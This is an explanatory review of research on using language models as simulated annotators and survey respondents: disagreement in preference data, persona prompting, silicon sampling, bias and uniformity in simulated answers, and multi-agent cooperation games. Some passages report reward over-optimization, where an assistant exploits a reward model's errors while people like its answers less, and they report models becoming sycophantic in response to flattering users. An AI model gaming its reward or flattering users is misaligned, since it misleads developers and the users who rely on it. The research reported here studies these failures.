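A minority taste can be lost even when the votes come from real people. With β at 0.1, even the 60/40 split makes the long answer 98% likely. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice, which turns 60/40 into 100/0.

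Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes behind two human preference datasets. Among pairs where at least one rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, so most of the disagreement was about taste or what a vague request meant.

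Keeping every vote lowered a reward model's average confidence from 79% to 67% on pairs where MultiPref raters agreed, but the model was still about as confident on contested pairs. So a developer can lose disagreement even when all the annotators are human. She can still look for it in the individual human votes, whereas votes from near-unanimous simulated annotators contain almost none.

### Adding disagreement on purpose

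In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human labels for harmful answers with feedback from a model that judged answers against a short list of written principles. This made the principles easier to inspect and let the developers change the objective without collecting new human labels. Because the model applied rules and did not have to imitate any group of raters, it did not need to reproduce how often raters disagree with each other.

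Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator meant to imitate human raters so that researchers could compare training methods before paying for human votes. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (66%), but it was far more consistent than they were. The team therefore created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and flipped a random 25% of the annotators' choices.

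They did this because of over-optimization. A reward model only estimates what people like, and an assistant that trains on it for long enough starts to exploit its mistakes. The scores keep rising while people like the answers less. To see which annotators reproduce this, Dubois and colleagues trained assistants based on the small model LLaMA 7B with three kinds of votes and increased the optimization step by step:

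| Source of the votes | Variability | Over-optimization | Trained assistant's win rate with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with flips | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

(Variability is how often one more vote contradicts the majority of three. The win rate is against an older OpenAI model, and the assistant won 44% of the time before this training.)

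The cleaner annotator did not reproduce the over-optimization seen with human raters. A researcher relying on it would have concluded that she could keep optimizing much longer than she really could. She would also have ranked the methods wrongly. With GPT-4's votes, generating 1,024 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one looked much better than reinforcement learning, but with human votes it was worse.

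However, over-optimization also seemed to appear when Dubois and colleagues added only the random flips. Noise may therefore have mattered more than differences in taste, and random flips contain no information about who disagrees with whom. The last column of the table also shows that the clean annotator's votes trained a better assistant than the noisy votes did. Variability was therefore harmful for training an assistant to release, although it was useful for studying training methods, since the simulator ranked 11 systems almost exactly as people did (a correlation of 0.98).

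The human raters were also unusually uniform. Dubois and colleagues kept the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time.

### The same experiment with people and their simulated counterparts

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the most direct comparison. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated chatbot answers and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

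- an ordinary Llama model
- the same model after training on the pooled 2023 ratings
- a personalised version, which also learned from each participant's own ratings
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

Each participant talked to all four models in each of four trials, which covered a free topic, personal values, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing. They ranked the models after every trial. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic traits, values and description of ideal AI behaviour. It ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after having its own conversations with the models in the other.

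People preferred both models trained on ratings to the ordinary one, and liked the one with a description in its prompt least. The personalised model beat the pooled one by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The simulated users broadly agreed. When Kirk and colleagues fitted an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to the rankings, the estimated strengths of the four models were nearly identical for people and simulated users (correlations of 0.99 and 0.98). Simulated users who read the real conversations put the pooled model slightly ahead of the personalised one, but the gap between the two was small among people too.

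So the simulated users were not unanimous. As a group, they divided over the four models much as people did. But they were poor at predicting which participant preferred which model:

| | People | Simulated, real conversations | Simulated, own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the participant's favourite model | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the first model shown best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
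| Ranked the last model shown best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Random guessing would give 25% in every row. The 68.8% is how often participants' ratings and rankings in the same trial had the same favourite. That is a demanding standard, because people might agree with themselves less a week later. Even so, 32.3% is very low. Participants chose the personalised model's first response as the best 31.8% of the time, so always naming that model would have done about as well.

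The other two rows help explain how the group result could be right when the individual ones were mostly wrong. Simulated users strongly favoured whichever model came first, although their prompt told them to ignore the order. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order in every trial, so the bias helped each model equally often and largely cancelled out. The bias also made the simulated users look divided, because part of their disagreement came from the order of the models, not the tastes of the people they were playing. A developer who checked only whether the votes were as divided as human votes would have found no problem.

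Simulated users also shared people's weakness for longer and more sycophantic answers, to about the same degree, whereas idealized raters would be expected to resist flattery.

Real and simulated users differed much more in their conversations than in their judgments. Real users brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and British immigration, while simulated users favoured general debates such as remote work and universal basic income. The simulated conversations were also far more similar to one another, most of all on emotional wellbeing. An AI grader rated simulated users' sycophancy towards the assistant at 3.4 out of 10, compared with 1.2 for real users.

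When a real user became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, whereas with simulated users it tended to become less so. A developer who used simulated users to test whether flattery escalates would therefore get the direction of this effect wrong, even though she would rank the models correctly.

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, an old model, and note that their persona prompt was of a common but simple kind. It told the simulated users to reflect their personal traits, which may be why they kept repeating their own profiles. The low temperature (0.1) probably also reduced their variety. A better simulator might do better on individuals, which is what personalisation requires. This one was good enough for choosing between an ordinary model and one trained on ratings.

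### Offence, safety and politeness

Disagreement matters most where raters decide what an assistant must not say. In DICES, a dataset that Hu and colleagues included in SimBench, 173 raters in the United States and India judged whether chatbot replies were unsafe. In one conversation, a user says they are fine, and the chatbot tells them they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Some people will find this considerate, and others will find it worrying from a chatbot that is supposed to offer support.

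*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that demographic groups differ significantly in their ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with the largest differences between age groups. Demographic persona prompts are the obvious way to recover such differences, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that a rater's profile hardly helped models predict that rater's judgment. Across three datasets, including DICES, accuracy was 58.7% without the profile and at most 58.9% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

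Disagreement comes mostly from differences between individual raters. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how raters judged the same text, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. A simulated panel with one typical member per group would therefore miss most of the real disagreement, even if it got every group average right. Silicon samples can understate the spread of opinion in surveys in the same way.

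Profiles were more useful for predicting averages. They reduced the squared error for groups from 0.263 to 0.230, and for all raters together from 0.191 to 0.132. The larger improvement in the overall average is surprising, because that average doesn't depend on which rater gave which answer. Without profiles, a model has little basis for varying its answers between raters, so it may predict that nearly everyone will be offended or nearly no one. Profiles could improve the average just by making the answers vary, even if the model assigns them to the wrong people.

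Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available traits with five open models. They measured agreement with human raters by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For toxic comments, the best combination improved agreement for four of the five models, raising Mistral's kappa, for example, from 0.276 to 0.323. For politeness, four models did best with no traits at all, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. For offensiveness, only race helped, and only for some models. Using all the traits was never best for toxicity, and it generally did worse than using one to three well-chosen traits. Because there are 255 ways to combine eight traits, some of the best combinations probably scored highest by chance.

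The wording of the prompt may add to the problem. One prompt in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) has the model explain each politeness rating "based on your demographic perspective". A real 60-year-old who finds an email rude rarely gets there by thinking about their age, so this instruction could encourage stereotypes.

Some group differences may be easier to simulate. According to an analysis cited in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), demographic groups in DICES differ in how bad a reply has to be before they call it unsafe, but differ little in which replies they flag. If so, one simulated annotator who ranks replies well could stand in for several groups, using a different threshold for each.

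A developer could also ask a model to predict how raters will split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On contested chatbot answers, predictions from ordinary assistants that reasoned step by step were off by 20 percentage points on average, and those from reasoning models by 24. In a small sample of cases where the two kinds of model gave different predictions, the reasoning models' explanations mostly relied on the idealized assumption that everyone would apply the rating guidelines in the same way, while those of the ordinary assistants took account of people's different backgrounds.

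A much smaller model trained on human votes was off by only 9 points, probably because it had just learned to forecast near-even splits. Ni and colleagues had selected pairs on which at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority, so a 50/50 forecast could never be off by more than 17 points. On a random sample of chatbot answers, the small model could not predict which pairs would divide raters.

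Simulated annotators appear to do better when they sort texts by written rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders and found that the models disagreed with the coders mostly on texts that the coders also disagreed about among themselves. Much of the apparent model error may therefore come from ambiguous texts or rules.

### Human votes are noisy too

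Defenders of simulated annotators can reply that human votes are unreliable too. Raters hurry, misread instructions and give opinions on things they have never thought about. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, while average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing these raters should not shift the average this much if their inconsistency were purely random, so they must have leaned in a particular direction.

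Some preferences recorded as human may come from a chatbot, because paid raters can ask one for the answer. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) concludes that this is uncommon but that researchers routinely approve such work. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), the researchers prohibited AI use, blocked browser agents and flagged raters who copied the text of a post, but they acknowledge that no such protocol can rule out AI use completely.

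Human votes are also expensive. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human vote costs $1.30 and a simulated one about a cent, so $1,000 buys 769 human votes or roughly 98,000 simulated ones. At every budget up to $1,000, assistants trained on simulated votes did at least as well as those trained on human votes. At $13,000, human votes produced the best assistant for two of the three base models on general helpfulness, but for none of them on summaries.

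This is a strong argument for simulated annotators as a cheap start, but it provides little evidence about disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues had their simulated annotator judge each pair 32 times and kept only the majority verdict. Its individual votes matched that verdict about 90% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other on 80% of helpfulness comparisons and 60% of summary comparisons. They also used another AI model to judge which assistant was better. That model agreed with the two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other, but this was measured on only 50 comparisons per task, and its judgments could still favor the style that simulated votes reward.

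Noise in human ratings shrinks the score differences a reward model learns, while simulated agreement enlarges them. Suppose 90% of people truly prefer one answer, but a quarter of raters click at random. The recorded split is then 80/20, and the score difference falls from 2.20 to 1.39. The reward model still ranks the preferred answer first, but it underestimates how strongly people favor it. If simulated annotators turn a 60/40 split into 98/2, the model overestimates it.

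Some human disagreement reflects consistent differences in judgment rather than noise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a chatbot's replies about mental health. One expert gave 170 replies a 4 for how well they kept to proper boundaries, and another gave 163 of those same replies a 2. Both were consistent, and an average of 3 would represent neither. Asking each rater to judge some pairs twice would help separate this kind of disagreement from carelessness, although Ghafouri and colleagues point out that two consistent raters may understand a word like "helpful" differently.

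Reward models can use real disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues built one that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and it was better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops a similar approach. Both need several votes per pair from raters who differ from one another in the ways users do.

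Simulated annotators could help the developer decide where to spend money on those votes. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that human raters agreed more with each other on pairs where AI ratings clearly favoured one answer. It suggests using fewer human raters for those pairs and more where the AI ratings are close. This would miss human disagreement on pairs like the necklace answers if simulated annotators confidently agreed on them, so the developer should also send human raters a random sample of the pairs where the AI ratings clearly favour one answer.

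## Surveys answered by simulated respondents

A survey respondent reports her own opinions, but a model playing her has to infer them from a persona prompt. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran the first large test of whether this works. They gave GPT-3, a base model from 2020, the backgrounds of thousands of real Americans and compared its answers with the Americans' own.

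### GPT-3 and three presidential elections

The backgrounds came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. Each was written in the first person and gave the respondent's race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and a few other traits. It ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and Argyle and colleagues recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name.

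| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, real respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3 matched the person's vote | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| The same, strong partisans only | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| The same, independents only | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 election result. But the backgrounds named each person's party, and a rule that everyone votes for their own party would also predict votes well. That rule doesn't help with independents, and GPT-3 predicted their 2020 votes little better than chance.

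Argyle and colleagues took the backgrounds from a representative survey because the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. The method combines two sources:

*Republican share = sum over all backgrounds of (chance that someone with this background votes Republican × share of voters with this background)*

The model provides the answers for each kind of person, and the survey determines how common each kind is. This corrects the mix of people, but not a wrong answer for a given kind of person.

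"Out of One, Many" says that a model needs algorithmic fidelity, which means that ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds are related in the model as they are in human groups. The paper proposes four tests of this. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and they should be able to infer from an answer the background the model was given. The answers should also follow naturally from that background and show the same relationships as human data.

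GPT-3 did well on the first test. When 2,873 people read short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, they judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be human. To test relationships between answers, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to 11 questions and had it predict the twelfth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the relationships differed from the human data by only 0.026 on average. However, each of these relationships is between a simulated answer and a real one, so the test doesn't show that the answers in a fully simulated interview would be related to each other as real answers are.

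Argyle and colleagues recommended GPT-3 for trying out ideas before an expensive study with people. They did not claim that it could simulate a particular individual.

### Too little spread

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites an early critique by Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who found that simulated answers vary too little and depend on the wording and timing of the prompt. Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play 7,530 ANES respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards various groups, from 0 to 100. The average ratings were roughly right, but the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party varied about half as much as in the real data (a standard deviation of 16 points, compared with 31).

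This would mislead anyone who used the simulation to plan a real study. A researcher testing whether partisan hostility had grown since 2012 would calculate that she needed 33 partisans. With the real spread and the real size of the change, she would need almost ten times as many.

Relationships between traits and feelings were also unreliable. Bisbee and colleagues found that 48% of the estimated associations between traits and ratings differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The answers to the same prompt also changed between April and July 2023 because OpenAI had updated the model. The coldest ratings became warmer, so a monthly tracking poll of simulated Americans would have wrongly shown that feelings had improved.

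ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans who had answered questions about immigration and ethics. The average answers were moderately accurate, but opinions still varied too little. Asking all the questions in one prompt halved the cost and gave results at least as good as asking them separately.

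A correct average can support a bad decision when the spread of answers is wrong. Suppose a town wants to close its main street to cars, and residents rate the plan from 0 to 10, where anything above 5 is a vote in favour. If half the residents rate it 9 and half rate it 1, the average is 5 and half of them vote in favour. If everyone rates it 5, the average is the same but nobody votes in favour.

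Suppose the council adds free parking nearby, which raises everyone's rating by one point. In the lukewarm town, everyone moves to 6 and the plan passes unanimously. In the divided town, ratings move to 10 and 2, and the vote is still tied. Improving the plan is enough in the lukewarm town, but in the divided town the council needs to negotiate with the opponents, who may be shopkeepers afraid of losing customers. A council that saw only lukewarm simulated residents would build the car park and anger half the town.

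### Opinions that fit together too well

People also differ in how they combine opinions. Many voters want both higher taxes on the rich and less immigration, although few parties offer that combination. Political scientists use the term "constraint" for the degree to which one opinion predicts another. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) recounts Philip Converse's 1964 argument that constraint is weak in the general public and stronger among people who follow politics closely.

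*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares answers from 28 models with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey, on 52 attitude questions. It measures constraint in two ways, both based on the correlations between answers.

One measure looks for the single scale, such as left to right, that accounts for as much of the variation in all the answers as possible. Statisticians call this scale the first principal component. If every pair of the 52 questions had the same correlation *r*, the scale would account for

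*share of variation = (1 + 51r) / 52*

That is 2% with no correlation between questions, 12% with a correlation of 0.1, and 41% with a correlation of 0.4.

The other measure uses the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 when no answers are related and 0 when at least one answer follows exactly from the others. For two questions with correlation *r*, it is 1 − *r*². This measure reflects all the relationships between answers, including those unrelated to the main scale.

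On both measures, simulated people's opinions were substantially more constrained than real people's. When Barrie and Cerina held demographic traits constant, constraint fell far more for the models than for people, so the models' opinions fit together largely because they follow from the same few traits. The models also put too much weight on the main scale and missed the smaller patterns in the human data.

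A simulation can get every total right and still make the answers to different questions too strongly correlated. Suppose half of voters support a tax, half support a limit on immigration, and the simulation reproduces both figures. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.2 among real voters, 40% of them support one policy but not the other. If it is 0.8 in the simulation, only 10% of simulated voters do. A campaign that wanted to win over these voters would wrongly conclude from the simulation that there were few of them.

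Argyle and colleagues' good result on relationships is consistent with this. They supplied 11 real answers, which already contained a person's unusual combinations of opinions, while Barrie and Cerina gave their models only traits.

### Correct totals from the wrong people

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether real people have simulated counterparts at all. They used 100 questions from each of two surveys, the American part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES, and calculated what they call the respondent coverage gap:

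1. Take 100 real people with the same traits, such as women in their thirties, and simulate 100 people with those traits.
2. For each real person, find the simulated person with the most similar set of answers and record the distance between them.
3. Find the distance that 95% of the real people fall within.
4. Divide it by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person.

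A result of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as a second sample of real people would, and higher results mean worse coverage.

| | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with the totals for each question corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Patchwork people | 1.16 | 1.25 |
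| Patchwork people with realistic correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |

A simple program creates the patchwork people by drawing each answer separately from the real totals. Such a person might combine one woman's view of abortion with another's view of taxes and a third's view of the police. These random combinations resembled real people more closely than the language models' respondents did. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only the program used the real totals. But when Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' totals, the models did only slightly better than the patchwork, and worse than the version with realistic correlations.

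The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B and two Google models produced simulated people who clustered around typical sets of answers, so unusual real respondents had no simulated counterpart. In the ANES, the other three models also produced people unlike anyone in the real sample. Adding more simulated people improved the scores only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. Two more capable models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored slightly better than the patchwork on the ANES.

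Suchecki and Florès offer an explanation for this. They took 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey and gave two models each person's country, nine facts about their life and their answers to 21 questions about values. The models then answered 15 other questions in that person's place.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that the profile explains | 19% | 62% | 47% |
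| Variation that it does not explain | 81% | 26% | 15% |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the person's real answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

(The first two rows are percentages of the total variation in real people's answers, so the models' figures need not add up to 100%.)

Two real people with the same profile often disagree because of things the profile leaves out, such as a job lost to a foreign competitor or a brother in politics. A model given that profile answers as the typical person with it would, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. Averages over large groups can still be accurate, because individual differences largely cancel out.

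The models also relied on whichever trait sounded most like the question. When a question asked about personal responsibility for the climate, the stated importance of caring for nature accounted for 62% of the variation that the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's. The country people lived in predicted their answers better than this trait did.

Part of the missing variation arises because Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini at a temperature of 0, so it always gave its most likely answer. But GPT-5-mini ran at a normal temperature, and its answers had even less unexplained variation. When they asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times, the variation between repeats was only 12% of the variation that profiles leave unexplained in real people's answers. This supports Madden's warning against treating repeated replies as different people.

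### Small errors in totals, larger ones in subgroups

Companies often buy surveys to learn about particular groups, and simulated samples tend to be less accurate for those groups. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, has published several comparisons of simulated and real responses. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports that in the first comparison, simulated totals for common political questions were within four percentage points of the real ones. The average error was ten points in subgroups and reached 30 in the smallest ones.

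Some of the largest errors probably come from the human sample, because a percentage based on 50 real people has a margin of error of about 14 points. But Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found large errors in large groups too. The simulation was off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole population.

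Errors like these can cancel out in the total. If 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a law, and the two groups are the same size, total support is 50%. A simulation that puts support at 76% and 24% is 14 points off for each party but right in total. Verasight's simulation made this kind of error, pulling every group towards an even split. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

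Accuracy also depends on how often pollsters have asked a question. The same simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Morris and Leff tested GPT-5.2 on 52 questions from pollsters and market researchers and found an average error of 14.5 points per answer option. The model was off by 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, and by 33 on whether employers respect online degrees. On questions that allowed several answers, it never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people chose.

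A company that checks a simulation against well-known polls will get too favourable an impression of it, because the model may have been trained on the results and those polls tend to cover subjects on which party affiliation predicts opinion well. Giving the model more information about each person does not reliably improve its answers. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, found that extra data about respondents' records and attitudes sometimes made the answers worse.

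### Approved, stereotyped and uniform answers

Simulated respondents can give answers that are socially approved, stereotyped or too uniform. These faults often occur together, but they have different effects and need different checks.

Uniform answers are the easiest problem to spot. Verasight's full tables for the GPT-5.2 test include a question about how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market. Among real Americans, 20% said "extremely important", 43% "somewhat important" and 37% something less. All the simulated respondents said "somewhat important", whatever their age, income, party or education. That matched the most common real answer but missed the 57% of people who answered differently.

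With stereotyped answers, the differences between groups are too large or run in the wrong direction. Another question asked how often it had been easy to get health care in the past six months:

| | Real, income under $50,000 | Real, over $150,000 | Simulated, under $50,000 | Simulated, over $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Usually | 33% | 34% | 0% | 96% |
| Sometimes | 17% | 10% | 100% | 4% |
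| Never | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Richer people in the real survey found health care somewhat easier to get, but the model turned this modest difference into an almost complete separation. It also reduced the variation within each group, and every simulated poorer respondent gave the same answer. The simulated respondents had more trouble getting care than real ones, so this error is not idealization.

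On another question, 47% of simulated Republicans and 7% of simulated Democrats said they rarely took a break from their digital devices. Among real people, Democrats were slightly more likely to say this (31%, against 24% of Republicans). The prompt may have contributed to the gap between the simulated groups, because it told the model to think hard about how each of its traits should affect its answer.

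Stereotypes can enter even earlier, when a model writes the personas. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by three models with what people wrote about themselves, and found that the models overemphasized race and used too much culturally coded language. When a model simulates policy opinions, it can be hard to tell whether it is using a stereotype or a sound generalization. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large survey of American voters, and found that the models performed poorly for subgroups and that there were reasons to doubt the reasoning behind their answers.

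Simulated respondents give socially approved answers more often than real people do, which skews survey totals. When Suchecki and Florès asked about interest in politics, 33% of real people said they were "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. Only 5% of Gemini's respondents and 8% of GPT-5-mini's were hardly or not at all interested, compared with 55% of real people. The simulated respondents also reported more worry about climate change and more confidence that they could take part in politics.

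A tester can check for each fault separately. Approved answers make totals wrong in the same direction on many questions, and stereotyped answers make the differences between groups wrong. Uniform answers can leave both the totals and the group averages correct, so the tester has to look at the variation within each group to find them. A simulation that passes one check may fail another, and fixing one fault can worsen another. For example, adding more traits to a persona prompt might make a uniform panel's answers more varied by making them more stereotyped.

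### What people say and what they do

Real people give approved answers too, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Suppose 50% of people exercised last week, but 65% tell an interviewer that they did. A simulated panel could go three ways:

- If 65% of simulated people say they exercised, the panel has copied the human survey, including its error.
- If 85% say so, it has exaggerated the error.
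- If 50% say so, it is wrong about the survey and right about exercise.

The first panel would rank best if compared only with the survey, but a company planning to build gyms would want the last one. Aaru's simulated heirs may be an example of the last kind.

The simulated respondents seem to exaggerate political interest, which real people probably already overstate. But the pattern is not consistent. Gemini's respondents trusted other people less than real respondents did, while GPT-5-mini's trusted them more. Life satisfaction barely shifted in either model, even though people may also like to appear content.

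Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried to reduce the bias by changing the wording. They put ten ANES questions to 5,441 simulated Americans, using two sizes of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. For nine, they identified the socially approved answer, such as "more" when the question was whether the government should spend more, less or the same on helping people pay for health insurance.

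They compared the original wording with four alternatives:

- a neutral version in the third person, which asked what "this respondent" would think
- a version that reversed the meaning of the question
- an instruction that encouraged analytical thinking
- an instruction that encouraged sincerity

The neutral third-person version moved the answers closer to the real ones for two of the three models and made approved answers less dominant. Reversing the question had mixed results, and the two instructions did not consistently help. But most of the improvements varied too much across the ten questions to suggest they would carry over to other questions.

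The exception was a further test that changed only the question's grammatical person. The change reliably reduced the lean towards approved answers for the smaller Llama model and GPT-4.1 mini, but it reliably improved the overall distribution of answers only for the Llama model.

Third-person questions also reduce the bias in people, who are more candid about what others think. The reason may be different in a model, where a question about "this respondent" is a request for a prediction. On SimBench, assistants were better at predicting answers than at role-play.

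The experiment can't fully separate a preference for approved answers from a political lean. Left-leaning people chose the approved answer more often on every question that had one, so a model with a liberal lean would produce much the same pattern. The target was also what people had told ANES interviewers, so a perfect result would have reproduced the human bias.

### Where simulated respondents do well

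The most useful favourable results come from tasks that need only averages or rankings. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2025 study by Maier and colleagues, who tested a method on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The model wrote a statement of how likely it was to buy the product instead of picking a number on a scale, and a program converted the text into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. The resulting ranking of products reached about 90% of the agreement that people reach with themselves when asked twice. The ratings also had a realistic spread, so the method avoids some of the uniformity that appears when a model has to choose an option directly.

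A product team that wants to drop the weakest five of 20 ideas could reasonably use such a ranking. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a similar conclusion from Prolific, a company that recruits real participants. Prolific simulated 996 Americans with increasingly detailed personas, up to full interview transcripts, and recommended the method for exploration but not for measurement. Using a small human sample to statistically correct the simulated answers may extend the method's use.

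In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. The stories differed in things such as income, length of life and working conditions. The paper reports that GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This is a real success, because the model has to know which life most people would prefer. But it doesn't mean GPT-5.4 chooses like an individual. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first life. A model that always picks the more popular life matches a random person's choice 70% of the time. Another random person's choice matches only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because that person sometimes prefers the less popular life.

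The same reasoning makes Suchecki and Florès's results look better. They write that simulated answers barely track the person behind the profile, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.26. But if the profile explains 19% of the variation in people's answers, the answers of two real people with the same profile would have a correlation of only about 0.19, which is lower than the models achieved.

The best possible prediction from the profile would have a correlation of about 0.44, so there is room for improvement. But to reach it, a model would have to give the typical answer for the profile every time, and the simulated panel would then show no disagreement between people with the same profile. A developer therefore has to choose between the best guess about each person and a realistic population.

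## Policy simulations: voluntary contributions and negotiated rules

Whether a policy works often depends on how people react to each other, which a survey of separate respondents can't show. For example, many people will help pay for a new playground only if their neighbours pay too. So some researchers have let several simulated people interact under a proposed rule. In some of these simulations, the simulated people cooperate too readily, and in others they almost never reach an agreement.

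### Paying into a common pot

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, wanted to know whether groups of simulated people could help policymakers encourage cooperation. They used a public goods game like Teo's, but with four players who have $20 each. The experimenter multiplies the common pot by 1.6 and divides it equally:

*final money = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × (all contributions) / 4*

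If all four players contribute $10, each ends up with $26. If one contributes nothing while the other three contribute $10, that player ends up with $32 and the others with $22 each. Each player gains by contributing less, but if nobody contributes, they all stay at $20. This is the free-rider problem, and it also affects taxes, because someone who evades them can still use the roads.

GPT-4o mini played each participant. The simulated players went one by one into a separate room and told a moderator how much they would contribute. Sreedhar and colleagues then changed the game in three ways that researchers had already tried with people:

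| Change to the game | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Calling it the "Teamwork Game" or the "Taxation Game" | Contributed 60% or 40% | Contributed more than 60% or less than 40% |
| Making contributions public | Contributed 6 points more | Contributed about 25 points more (60%, up from 35%) |
| Giving a player with $80 poorer partners instead of equally rich ones | Contributed much less | Contributed about 19 points less (44%, down from 63%) |

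The simulation reproduced the direction of all three effects but exaggerated at least two. In a later version with several rounds, the two names led to first-round contributions of 75% and 30%, more than twice the human gap. The simulated effect of making contributions public was four times the real one.

That last comparison is not quite fair, because the human figure comes from a review of 71 studies of repeated games, whereas the simulated players played only once and could overhear what earlier players gave. Hearing a partner offer $12 just before choosing may have a stronger effect. The samples were also small, with five games for each version of the publicity test. The effect of poorer partners was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test.

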